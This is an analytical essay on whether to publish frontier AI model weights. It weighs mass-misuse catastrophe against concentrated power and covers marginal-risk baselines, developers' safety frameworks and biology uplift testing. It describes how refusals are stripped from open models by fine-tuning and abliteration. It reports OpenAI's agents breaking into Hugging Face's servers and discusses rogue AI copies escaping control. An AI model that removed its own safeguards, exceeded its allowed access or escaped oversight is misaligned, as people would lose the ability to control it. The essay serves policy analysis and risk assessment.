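# Releasing AI model weights: weighing mass misuse against concentrated power

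## What releasing weights means, and two ways to define catastrophe

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is mainly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model behaves. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights as a file, so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it, and nobody can take it back. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of the most capable current models, called frontier models. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much a published model would help a terrorist, and partly about which catastrophe to worry about. A release that makes mass killing easier may also make it harder for a few firms or one government to gain lasting control over everybody else.

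### The letter and the reply

In July 2026, advocates of the main positions argued in public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* traces the dispute to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its weights. US officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of such models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

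On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Palantir, IBM and the Linux Foundation, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that these three had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed that weekend. By 2 August, Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235, and Microsoft's copy of the letter has since grown to about 270 names. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still did not sign. On 27 July it instead published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

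The signatories' case is mostly economic. They argue that a startup or university can build on an open-weight model without training one from scratch, keep its data in house, and avoid depending on a single supplier. Competition among many builders lowers prices and prevents the gains from AI from being concentrated in "a few hands". They also argue that openness improves safety, because outsiders cannot see how a closed model fails, relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, and defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they do not think this justifies prohibition. They ask for wider access to compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run models), investment in shared datasets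 and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions".

Amodei agrees with much of this. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and he agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He denies that Anthropic ever advocated banning them. He argues that barring American firms from using Chinese models would do little to stop bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, and would mainly protect US AI companies from competition. He disagrees with the signatories' claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and he worries most about biology. He wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to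 crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He also wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

So neither side asks for a ban, and on distillation both favour targeted legal and commercial measures. In practice, they disagree largely about timing. The signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants testing before release. The difference is modest for a closed model, since a developer who learns of a harm can change the model or switch it off. But if a harm is demonstrated only after an open-weight model is released, protections come too late for that model, as the signatories' own concession implies.

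### What each side stands to gain

Open-weight models widen the demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of big developers, as The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* explains. According to Știrile ProTV's *De ce Trump şi JD Vance au intervenit personal*, Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, and has invested in Reflection AI, an American company that released its first open-weight model in October 2026. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* adds that many signatories want to reduce the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Others buy a lot of AI and want to pay less for it.

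Anthropic sells access to closed models, and in its share-sale prospectus it attributes "substantially all" of its revenue to its AI tools, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The same article cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. At Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still collected nearly two-thirds of the spending there, a position a company would want to defend. It also has a grievance against Moonshot, which the White House accused of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

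The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* collects several critics' responses, including those of the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who attributed Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter to corporate strategy, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who accused the company of trying to "kneecap" open source. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models. This does not quite contradict Amodei's denial that he was seeking a ban on open-weight models as a category, since a company could press for action against particular Chinese models without seeking such a ban. OpenAI's position is stranger, since it signed the letter.

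A company can have a commercial motive for making a true claim, so none of this shows who is right. Some of what Amodei wants would also burden Anthropic, since mandatory tests would apply to Claude, and he held the same view of published weights for years before Kimi K3 appeared. Sacks counters, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), that safety rules can entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. His argument is a reason to look closely at how a testing rule would treat small developers, but it doesn't show that the tests would find nothing. Amodei says he would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and academia.

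### What changes when the weights are public

A large model's weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time to make the model better at its task. The finished file holds whatever the model has learned, including knowledge the developer would rather not share.

Anyone who has the file can train the model further. This is called fine-tuning, and it usually takes far fewer examples than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records so that it writes better discharge notes, while someone else might fine-tune the same model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Another technique, called abliteration, makes a model stop refusing requests, good and bad alike. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated".

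A developer who makes a model fully open-source publishes the training data and code along with the weights, so outsiders can study how the model was made and, with enough money, rebuild it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights but typically keep the data and code private, as The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* notes. With a closed model, outsiders get none of these and can only send requests to servers that the developer or a partner runs, and receive answers. For the question of catastrophe, the weights matter more than the data and code. Training an advanced model can cost billions of dollars, so published data and code are of immediate use only to those who can afford the training, whereas published weights are ready to run.

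If someone asks a closed model for help with a weapon, the request passes through the company's servers, where filters may block it and staff may notice a pattern. Anthropic, for example, found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Each of those steps depended on Anthropic running the model itself. If someone instead runs an open-weight model on his own machine, the developer can't see his requests and has no account to ban. It also can't add a better filter to copies people have already downloaded, or recall them.

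Some oversight remains after weights are released. Many users run open-weight models through a hosting company instead of downloading them, and the company can monitor its customers and refuse them service. A careful criminal will avoid such hosts but will still need enough hardware to run the model, a limit that matters more for some dangers than for others.

Releasing weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later.

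A developer that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw the model later, but a government can also force it to. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no practical way to check nationality across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. They stayed off for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). No government could have done this to a model whose weights were already on thousands of computers. Someone who fears engineered pandemics will see the June order as proof that a model can be shut off in an emergency, while someone who fears governments will notice that a government forced the shutdown.

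According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an entity organised by the company's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, while a trust of financially disinterested trustees will generally choose a majority of the board. This arrangement may be sensible, but it means that a fairly small number of identifiable people decide what happens to one of Anthropic's closed models and on what terms the rest of the world may use it.

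### Two definitions

In his reply, Amodei worries most that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to secure permanent military superiority or to repress their own people severely. His second worry is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their makers did not intend. The two worries call for separate definitions of catastrophe.

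On the **mass-misuse definition**, a catastrophe happens when people using AI, or AI running outside anyone's control, cause very many deaths or comparable damage, such as the long collapse of a country's power and water supply. The definition needs a threshold, and any choice is somewhat arbitrary, though ten deaths are too few and ten million are plainly enough. A natural pandemic does not qualify, however many people it kills, because AI did not cause it. The damage does not have to be permanent, so an event still counts even if the world has rebuilt everything twenty years later.

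On the **power-concentration definition**, a catastrophe occurs when a small group, such as the leadership of a firm or a faction inside a government, gains irreversible control over everyone else, with or without deaths. One form is state capture, where a small group takes over the powers of government, or a government takes over AI to secure its own hold on power. Another is value lock-in, where one set of values becomes so fixed in institutions or AI systems that later people cannot change it. Value lock-in fits the definition a little awkwardly, because the values would stay in force even if the people who installed them died or regretted it. It still belongs here because, as with irreversible control by a small group, later generations cannot correct a mistake.

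"Nobody can reverse" is the hardest part of the definition to meet. Most rulers in history wanted to stay in power permanently and failed. They lost elections or wars, their soldiers stopped obeying, relatives killed them, or they got old. Nobody can tell on the day of a coup whether it will be permanent, so in practice the definition applies when none of the usual ways of removing a ruler would still work.

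The signatories of the July letter worry about a much milder kind of concentration, which affects prices, suppliers and who shares in the gains. Better products and antitrust cases can end that kind of dominance, and often have. It would lead to catastrophe only if a dominant position in AI became control that no rival, court or voter could undo. That may be true of AI, but the signatories do not claim it, so their letter is not evidence about permanent domination.

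### Four cases

The first case is a pandemic that someone engineers with the help of an AI model. It kills 30 million people, roughly one in every 270 alive, and governments, hospitals and economies recover within some years. This is clearly a catastrophe under the mass-misuse definition, but not under the power-concentration definition, because nobody gains control over anyone else. People who use the power-concentration definition may still think the pandemic is one of the worst things that could happen, while holding that a world that can recover is fundamentally different from one that cannot.

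A dictatorship that used AI systems to run the police, the administration and the army would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order. If it took power without bloodshed, lasted, and let nobody starve, the mass-misuse definition would not count it as a catastrophe, which many people see as a defect. Stretching "comparable damage" to include the loss of everyone's freedom would fix this, but "catastrophe" would then cover both kinds of harm, and the conflict between them would remain but be harder to see.

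One firm owning most of the economy is harder to classify. It falls outside the mass-misuse definition because it involves no mass deaths. Whether it counts as power concentration depends on what the ownership allows. If a legislature can tax the firm or break it up, and a court can make it comply, then its owners are extraordinarily rich but still answer to the government. If the firm's systems also run the police and the elections, or the government can't function without the firm, then the firm may refuse to pay its taxes and the government could do little about it.

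Finally, suppose copies of an AI system are running on computers around the world and acting on their own, with nobody able to shut them down. This is usually called a rogue deployment. Loss of control does not by itself satisfy either definition. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, which was alarming but far from a catastrophe in either sense. Those agents belonged to a closed developer, so keeping weights private does not guarantee that such incidents won't happen. If the copies went on to kill millions or wreck essential systems, the mass-misuse definition would apply. If they took over and nobody could dislodge them, the power-concentration definition should apply too. It is worded with a small group of people in mind, but that distinction would matter little once the AI was in charge.

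| Case | Mass-misuse definition | Power-concentration definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic kills 30 million; institutions recover | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Bloodless permanent dictatorship | Not a catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| One firm owns most of the economy | Not a catastrophe | Catastrophe only if nobody can undo its control |
| AI copies act beyond anyone's control | Catastrophe only if they cause mass death or comparable damage | Catastrophe only if they, or people directing them, gain lasting control |

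Real events could move from one row to another. A government might take emergency powers during an engineered pandemic and never give them back, or a dictator who cannot be removed might start killing people.

### How release can change sign

Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a model would raise the chance of a mass-misuse catastrophe over the next ten years from 2.0% to 2.3%. Suppose it would also lower the chance of a power-concentration catastrophe from 5.0% to 4.6%, because more companies and countries would have strong AI of their own. Two people could agree on all these figures and still disagree about release. Someone who uses only the mass-misuse definition would oppose it because it adds 0.3 percentage points of risk, while someone who uses only the power-concentration definition would support it because it removes 0.4. Someone who cares about both catastrophes can't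 simply subtract 0.3 from 0.4, because one catastrophe may be worse than the other.

If open models help defenders more than attackers, as the signatories believe, then release reduces the danger of mass misuse as well as that of concentrated power, so it lowers the risk of catastrophe under both definitions. But release might also do nothing about concentrated power, or make it worse, for instance by giving a repressive government a good surveillance tool for free. Amodei thinks it is irrelevant to the authoritarian threat whether a model is open, since the most dangerous one may be trained in secret and given only to an army and a security ministry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks open models do protect against concentrated power, at least at home. In a later statement to a White House committee, which Tom's Hardware covered in *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light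 on Nvidia’s next steps*, he argued that open models keep the freedom to build with AI from being "limited to a handful of companies".

Two people can share a definition of catastrophe and still disagree because they expect different consequences. In their dispute over attackers and defenders, for example, Amodei and the signatories both regard a devastating cyberattack as a disaster but disagree about whether open weights make one more likely. Evidence could shift their views, but no laboratory result will settle whether a bloodless dictatorship is worse than a recoverable pandemic. Asking each party what finding would change their mind helps distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. If someone would support release once tests showed that the model gives no real help with pathogens, the disagreement is about facts. If no test result would make a difference, it is probably about definitions,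 or about something they have not mentioned.

Pre-release testing is also limited here, because a laboratory can measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task but has no comparable test for how much releasing it would weaken a future dictator. A rule based entirely on pre-release tests will therefore tend to account for the dangers of release and miss any protection it offers, even if everyone applies the rule honestly. People also often make the opposite mistake, answering a warning about engineered viruses by saying that closed labs are becoming monopolies. That may be true and important, but it doesn't reduce the risk from engineered viruses.

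### Who has to decide

A developer decides whether to release the weights of its own model. Moonshot made that decision for Kimi K3, and OpenAI makes it repeatedly, as it sells closed models and has also published an open one. The developer knows the model better than outsiders do and can delay a release until it finishes its own tests. But it also has sales to consider, and if it keeps a very capable model closed, it may itself become the concentrated power that others fear.

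Regulators set rules for many developers at once, including foreign ones they can't force to comply. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration told leading developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, and by November it was considering whether to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, The Straits Times reported. Regulators are not neutral when they apply the power-concentration definition, because they work for a government, and a government is one of the groups that might end up with irreversible control.

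A funder usually chooses before the model exists. An investor (such as Nvidia in the case of Reflection AI) or a charity paying for open research can attach conditions to its funding, for example independent testing before release, but it loses that leverage once the model is released.

Others, such as academics, journalists, judges and independent testers, must assess a release but can't stop it. They often have to rely on the developer's account of its own results. Some also have a stake in whether weights are released. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can modify and study open-weight models more freely than closed ones.

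## Choosing what the release is compared with

Anyone who estimates the danger of publishing a model's weights is comparing what happens if the developer publishes them with what happens if it does not. The situation without the release is the baseline, and the risk that the release adds to it is the marginal risk. "Marginal" here means additional, so a marginal risk can be large. Two people who agree on what a model can do may still disagree about its marginal risk if one assumes that a criminal without the model would have only a search engine and the other assumes that he would have last month's open-weight model from another company.

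### The six steps

The usual procedure comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors worked mostly at universities and nonprofits, though a few worked at companies that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They adapted the procedure from threat modelling in computer security, and they apply it to one kind of misuse at a time:

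1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding flaws in software and writing malware need separate analyses.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk on top of this. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little.
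5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, counting new defences that open models may themselves make possible.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases, one of which was fake sexual images made without the subject's consent. People made these in Photoshop long before open image models existed, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. But anyone can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person, and people with no skill can then use the result, sometimes on a phone. Closed developers can at least try to block such requests. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk and no good defence.

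In the other case, attackers use a model to search software for flaws. Attackers and defenders both already had automated tools for this, defenders could run the new models on their own systems, and the authors knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. So in February 2024 they judged the marginal risk low. As step six requires, they also stated their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anyone who cites the conclusion now has to check whether that assumption still holds.

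Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies may still be right that open models are dangerous, but on their own they don't show that open models add to the existing danger.

The procedure also has acknowledged gaps. It can't deal with risks that nobody has thought of, and it offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. It leaves out scenarios in which AI systems take over, where the idea of a baseline is questionable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more numerical version, in which analysts first estimate how likely an attack is without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimate what the models add. The paper notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline of this kind.

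### One model, several answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that twelve groups a year seriously try to break into a water utility's control system. With web search and ordinary hacking tools, each group has a 2% chance of success. A closed model raises this to 3%, because its safeguards block most but not all of the help it could give. The best open-weight model already available raises it to 7% once someone removes its refusals. A developer wants to publish a new model that would raise it to 8% with its refusals removed, and forecasters expect another company to publish an equally capable one in four months.

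| What the groups have without the release | Chance of success without it | Added by the release | Extra successful attacks in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary tools | 2% | 6 points | 0.72 |
| Closed models with safeguards | 3% | 5 points | 0.60 |
| The best open-weight model already published | 7% | 1 point | 0.12 |
| The same, plus an equal of the new model after four months | 7%, then 8% | 1 point, for four months | 0.04 |

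The highest figure is 18 times the lowest, even though the model is the same in every comparison. If the other company had published its equivalent model last week, the added risk would be zero.

The web-search row measures how much language models altogether have helped attackers, but a developer cannot change most of that by withholding one model. Even so, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Raman, Madkour and colleagues, studies of how much a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks typically compare it with internet searches, sometimes without saying so. The closed-model row suits a developer who is choosing between selling access and publishing the weights when no comparable open model exists. Kapoor and colleagues warn that safeguards on closed models fail too, so analysts should measure how well they work instead of assuming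 that a closed release is safe.

For a developer deciding alone, the relevant rows are the lower two, since a determined attacker will use the best tool he can get. The forecast row is also the easiest to abuse, because the company that wants to publish usually makes the forecast. The rival may be late or decide to hold back its weights. If there is only an even chance that the rival publishes on time, and otherwise nobody matches the model that year, the expected number of additional attacks doubles from 0.04 to 0.08.

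The comparison also has to treat both models alike, so a new model with its refusals intact should not be compared with an older one that somebody has already modified. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that testers should measure the capability a well-resourced user could extract by fine-tuning, as OpenAI did by training its open model gpt-oss for misuse before publishing it.

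Releasing a model that is only as dangerous as one already available rarely adds exactly zero risk of misuse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions under which it would add none. Criminals must know about the existing model and be able to switch to it easily, and using both models together must give them no extra help. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. An equally dangerous model from a famous company could also add some risk if the existing one is obscure.

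### When every step is small

Suppose five companies publish models one after another, and each publishes if its new model raises a group's chance of success by no more than 1.5 percentage points over the best open-weight model available.

| Release | Chance of success | Added over the previous release | Added over web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 3.4% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
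| 2 | 4.8% | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 6.2% | 1.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 4 | 7.6% | 1.4 points | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 9.0% | 1.4 points | 7.0 points |

Every release complies with the rule, yet with twelve groups a year, successful attacks rise from about one every four years to about one a year. A rule that limits the relative increase in risk is worse over a long series of releases. If each release is allowed to raise the risk by a fifth, five releases can multiply it by about 2.5 and ten by about 6.

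The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) warned that small additions of this kind could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Raman and colleagues object most strongly when a developer compares a new open-weight model with its own previous one, because the developer cannot withdraw the earlier model. They call this kind of comparison a "slippery slope".

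The company behind the fifth release can correctly reply that four models are already out and nobody can recall them, so the groups would still have a 7.6% chance if it refused to publish. Its refusal would prevent 1.4 points of risk, not 7.0, and choosing a different baseline does not change that.

But the companies behind releases two, three and four could all have given the same reply, and once the fifth model is out, the company behind the sixth can use it as an excuse. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a starker example, while admitting that it is oversimplified. Several companies race to build a superintelligent AI, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. In this example, the chance of disaster is 72% with one company, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three. The third company adds less than three points, so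 once several are racing, none of them can reduce the danger much by dropping out alone.

So the right baseline depends on who is deciding. A single company should take other companies' published models as given, but not its own earlier releases, which it chose to make. A regulator with authority over all five companies should compare letting all five publish with stopping some of them. If it has authority over only three, its baseline should include whatever the other two publish.

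One remedy is to keep a fixed baseline next to the moving one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use, and recommends that they say which one. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows a fixed baseline of this sort for judging whether a model could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons. The comparison can be with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

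A fixed baseline only measures the total, so somebody has to set a cumulative limit to stop it growing. If the limit in the example were 5 points over web search, the first three releases would pass and the fourth would not. But a limit that bound only some companies would do little once the others had passed it. Strengthening defences may then be more useful. If the utilities repaired their systems so that every group's chance fell by half, the chance after five releases would be 4.5%, which is 2.5 points above where it started and within the limit.

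Comparing a new system with existing ones need not lower standards. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so a new railway has to be as safe as good existing railways. A company that compares its AI model with the riskiest one in circulation only has to be as safe as the worst, and its model adds to those in circulation instead of replacing them.

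### Counting the protection in the same way

Open weights may protect people against monopoly, and that benefit also has to be measured against a baseline. Suppose, again with invented prices, that a closed supplier could charge hospitals $10 for some quantity of work if there were no alternative. Competing hosts already sell an open-weight model that does the work nearly as well for $3, so the supplier can't charge much more than that. A slightly better open-weight model might bring the price down to $2.80. Its marginal benefit is 20 cents, although the benefit of having open models at all is $7.20.

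Using different baselines for danger and protection is the easiest way to get the answer one wants. Someone who favours release may measure the danger against the best open model (1 point in the water-utility example) and the benefit against a world with only closed models ($7.20). An opponent can do the reverse, citing 6 points of danger over web search and 20 cents of benefit over the best open model. An honest comparison uses the same baseline for both, which gives 1 point and 20 cents against the best open model, or 5 points and $7.20 against a world with only closed models. When an equal open model already exists, a release adds almost no danger and usually very little protection, while a release that goes far beyond existing open models may add a lot of both.

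But a second model of equal quality matters more if the first comes from a country whose models the government may ban, or if its developer stops publishing new versions. A second model also helps when too many applications depend on one model and share its flaws. Kapoor and colleagues compare this problem with the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which exposed a huge number of computers because they relied on similar processors.

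Small losses of protection also add up. If five companies each keep a model closed because someone else's open model is good enough, open models may fall years behind, even though no company intended it and each decision made little difference on its own. How much protection is at stake is uncertain, though. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether open-weight releases help or harm competition overall.

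### Advice from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models that President Biden's executive order on AI had requested. The agency thought the evidence was too thin to justify restrictions, though it did not rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the marginal risks and be ready to act if they grew. This advice was reasonable for models that were well behind the frontier. But monitoring can catch a gradual rise in risk only if somebody adds up the increases from one release to the next, and the government has less evidence for doing so since it decided in 2026 to leave open-weight models out of its voluntary tests.

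By February 2026 the gap had narrowed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) estimates that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. It still presents marginal risk as a way to assess open-weight models, but repeats the warning that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, and raises the question of whether some open-weight models should meet special requirements. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a firmer position. It points out that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is no evidence of safety, and that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ too much in capability for one rule to suit them all.

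The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues is an unusual collaboration between Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and therefore has an interest in the rules being workable. Z.AI has also accepted some delay itself. In August 2026, it let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model before it published the weights.

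Tse and colleagues want developers to compare a new open-weight model with existing tools and closed models, and to scale their scrutiny of it to the result. A model beyond the closed frontier should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and monitoring after release. A model at the frontier needs standardised tests, and one well below it needs only light checks. They also say that small risks compound over successive releases, and they ask developers to periodically review whether to change the threshold for release.

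The scale of effort understates the risk from an open-weight model that matches the best closed model in skill, because the closed one comes with safeguards and account bans. In the water-utility example, a criminal using the closed model had a 3% chance of success, and would have a far higher chance with an equally skilled model that lacked safeguards. Testing for an open-weight model at the frontier should therefore be closer to the top tier than the middle one. The scale also moves with the frontier, so a model that would get an audit today could get light checks in two years. That is fine if defences have improved in the meantime. The framework does allow for this elsewhere, with "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and a threshold that depends on how much harm a society can absorb.

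### Safety rules that loosen when a rival publishes

Several large developers have included comparisons with their rivals in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which tests and safeguards a dangerous model requires. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, found such comparisons in at least six of the thirteen published frameworks. The table shows four of these, leaving out OpenAI's and Anthropic's, as they stood then.

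| Developer | Version | Effect of a rival's equally capable model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower the safeguards it requires, under conditions |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | It carries out its own plans regardless, but does not promise to meet its stricter industry-wide recommendations alone |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may lower security if public models with weaker security are as capable |
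| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if the attack would not occur without it |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers the help a model gives beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It counts help beyond other public research or tools, which may include models |

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. The *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

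Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make such judgements, because they know little about each other's models and safeguards. Open weights partly solve this, since anybody can test the rival's model and see how easily its refusals can be removed. The effect on total risk is still hard to judge, especially for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. And if OpenAI wanted to use the clause to publish its own weights, it would struggle to stay "more protective" than the rival, since users could strip its safeguards too. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data might help, and Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences.

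Meta's wording loosens the rules less visibly. If two models could each make an attack possible, removing either one would not prevent the attack, so neither counts as critical. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to a worker who develops cancer after asbestos exposure at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused it. Each mine's operator can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts hold all the operators liable.

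Anthropic used to have a clause similar to OpenAI's. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its commitment to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It argues that if careful companies pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On the day Anthropic announced the change, one of its employees wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if its rivals did not make similar ones.

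These clauses complicate the estimate for an open-weight release, because analysts normally assume that other developers' safeguards stay the same. Suppose that three of the twelve groups can't run a large open-weight model and use a closed one instead. The new release raises the other nine groups' chance of success by 1 percentage point each, which adds 0.09 successful attacks a year. If the closed developer responds by relaxing its safeguards, and the three groups' chance rises from 3% to 5%, that adds another 0.06 attacks a year.

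## Measuring help with biological weapons

The water-utility example used invented numbers. Weighing a real release requires real ones, which nobody has for biological weapons because no laboratory can ask volunteers to build a weapon and count how many succeed. Testers instead measure how well a model answers hard questions about laboratory work, or how far beginners get with harmless experiments when they can ask a model for help. Somebody then has to judge how well these results would carry over to an attack.

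### Testing the version an attacker would have

A tester first has to decide whose chances of making a biological weapon the model might raise. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic distinguishes helping people with a basic technical background make a known weapon from helping experts make a new one. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how models refuse dangerous biology questions, lists developers' assessments of some leading closed models as of mid-2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High. Anthropic thought Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with a basic background, but did not think it met the threshold for experts. Google DeepMind put Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level.

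Open-weight models should be tested without their safeguards, because removing them can greatly change the result. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss questions about planning a biological attack. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. A version that no longer refused scored higher than the experts, who scored roughly 20%.

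RAND, an American research institute, tested several open-weight models in 2026. Steph Guerra, the molecular biologist who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said in a RAND interview that stripping the models' safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors, and that their abilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She named no models and gave no scores, so they could still be several months behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers can study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones, so a release may weaken other companies' safeguards too.

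RAND's study is recent, but it tested models. Guerra called getting information out of a model "one small step" on the way to an attack. She also said that testing the whole path is very hard, so her team relies on snapshots of parts of it.

Most developers do less than this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

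### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues at the company used its best internal methods to train one version for biology and another for hacking, and kept both private. The attacker they had in mind could improve an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch, and had technical skill, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, far more than a lone amateur has.

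The comparison model was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. For biology, the comparison included three open-weight models as well, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The version of o3 used in the biology tests also did not refuse requests.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the other three. On tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as high as the unmodified gpt-oss.

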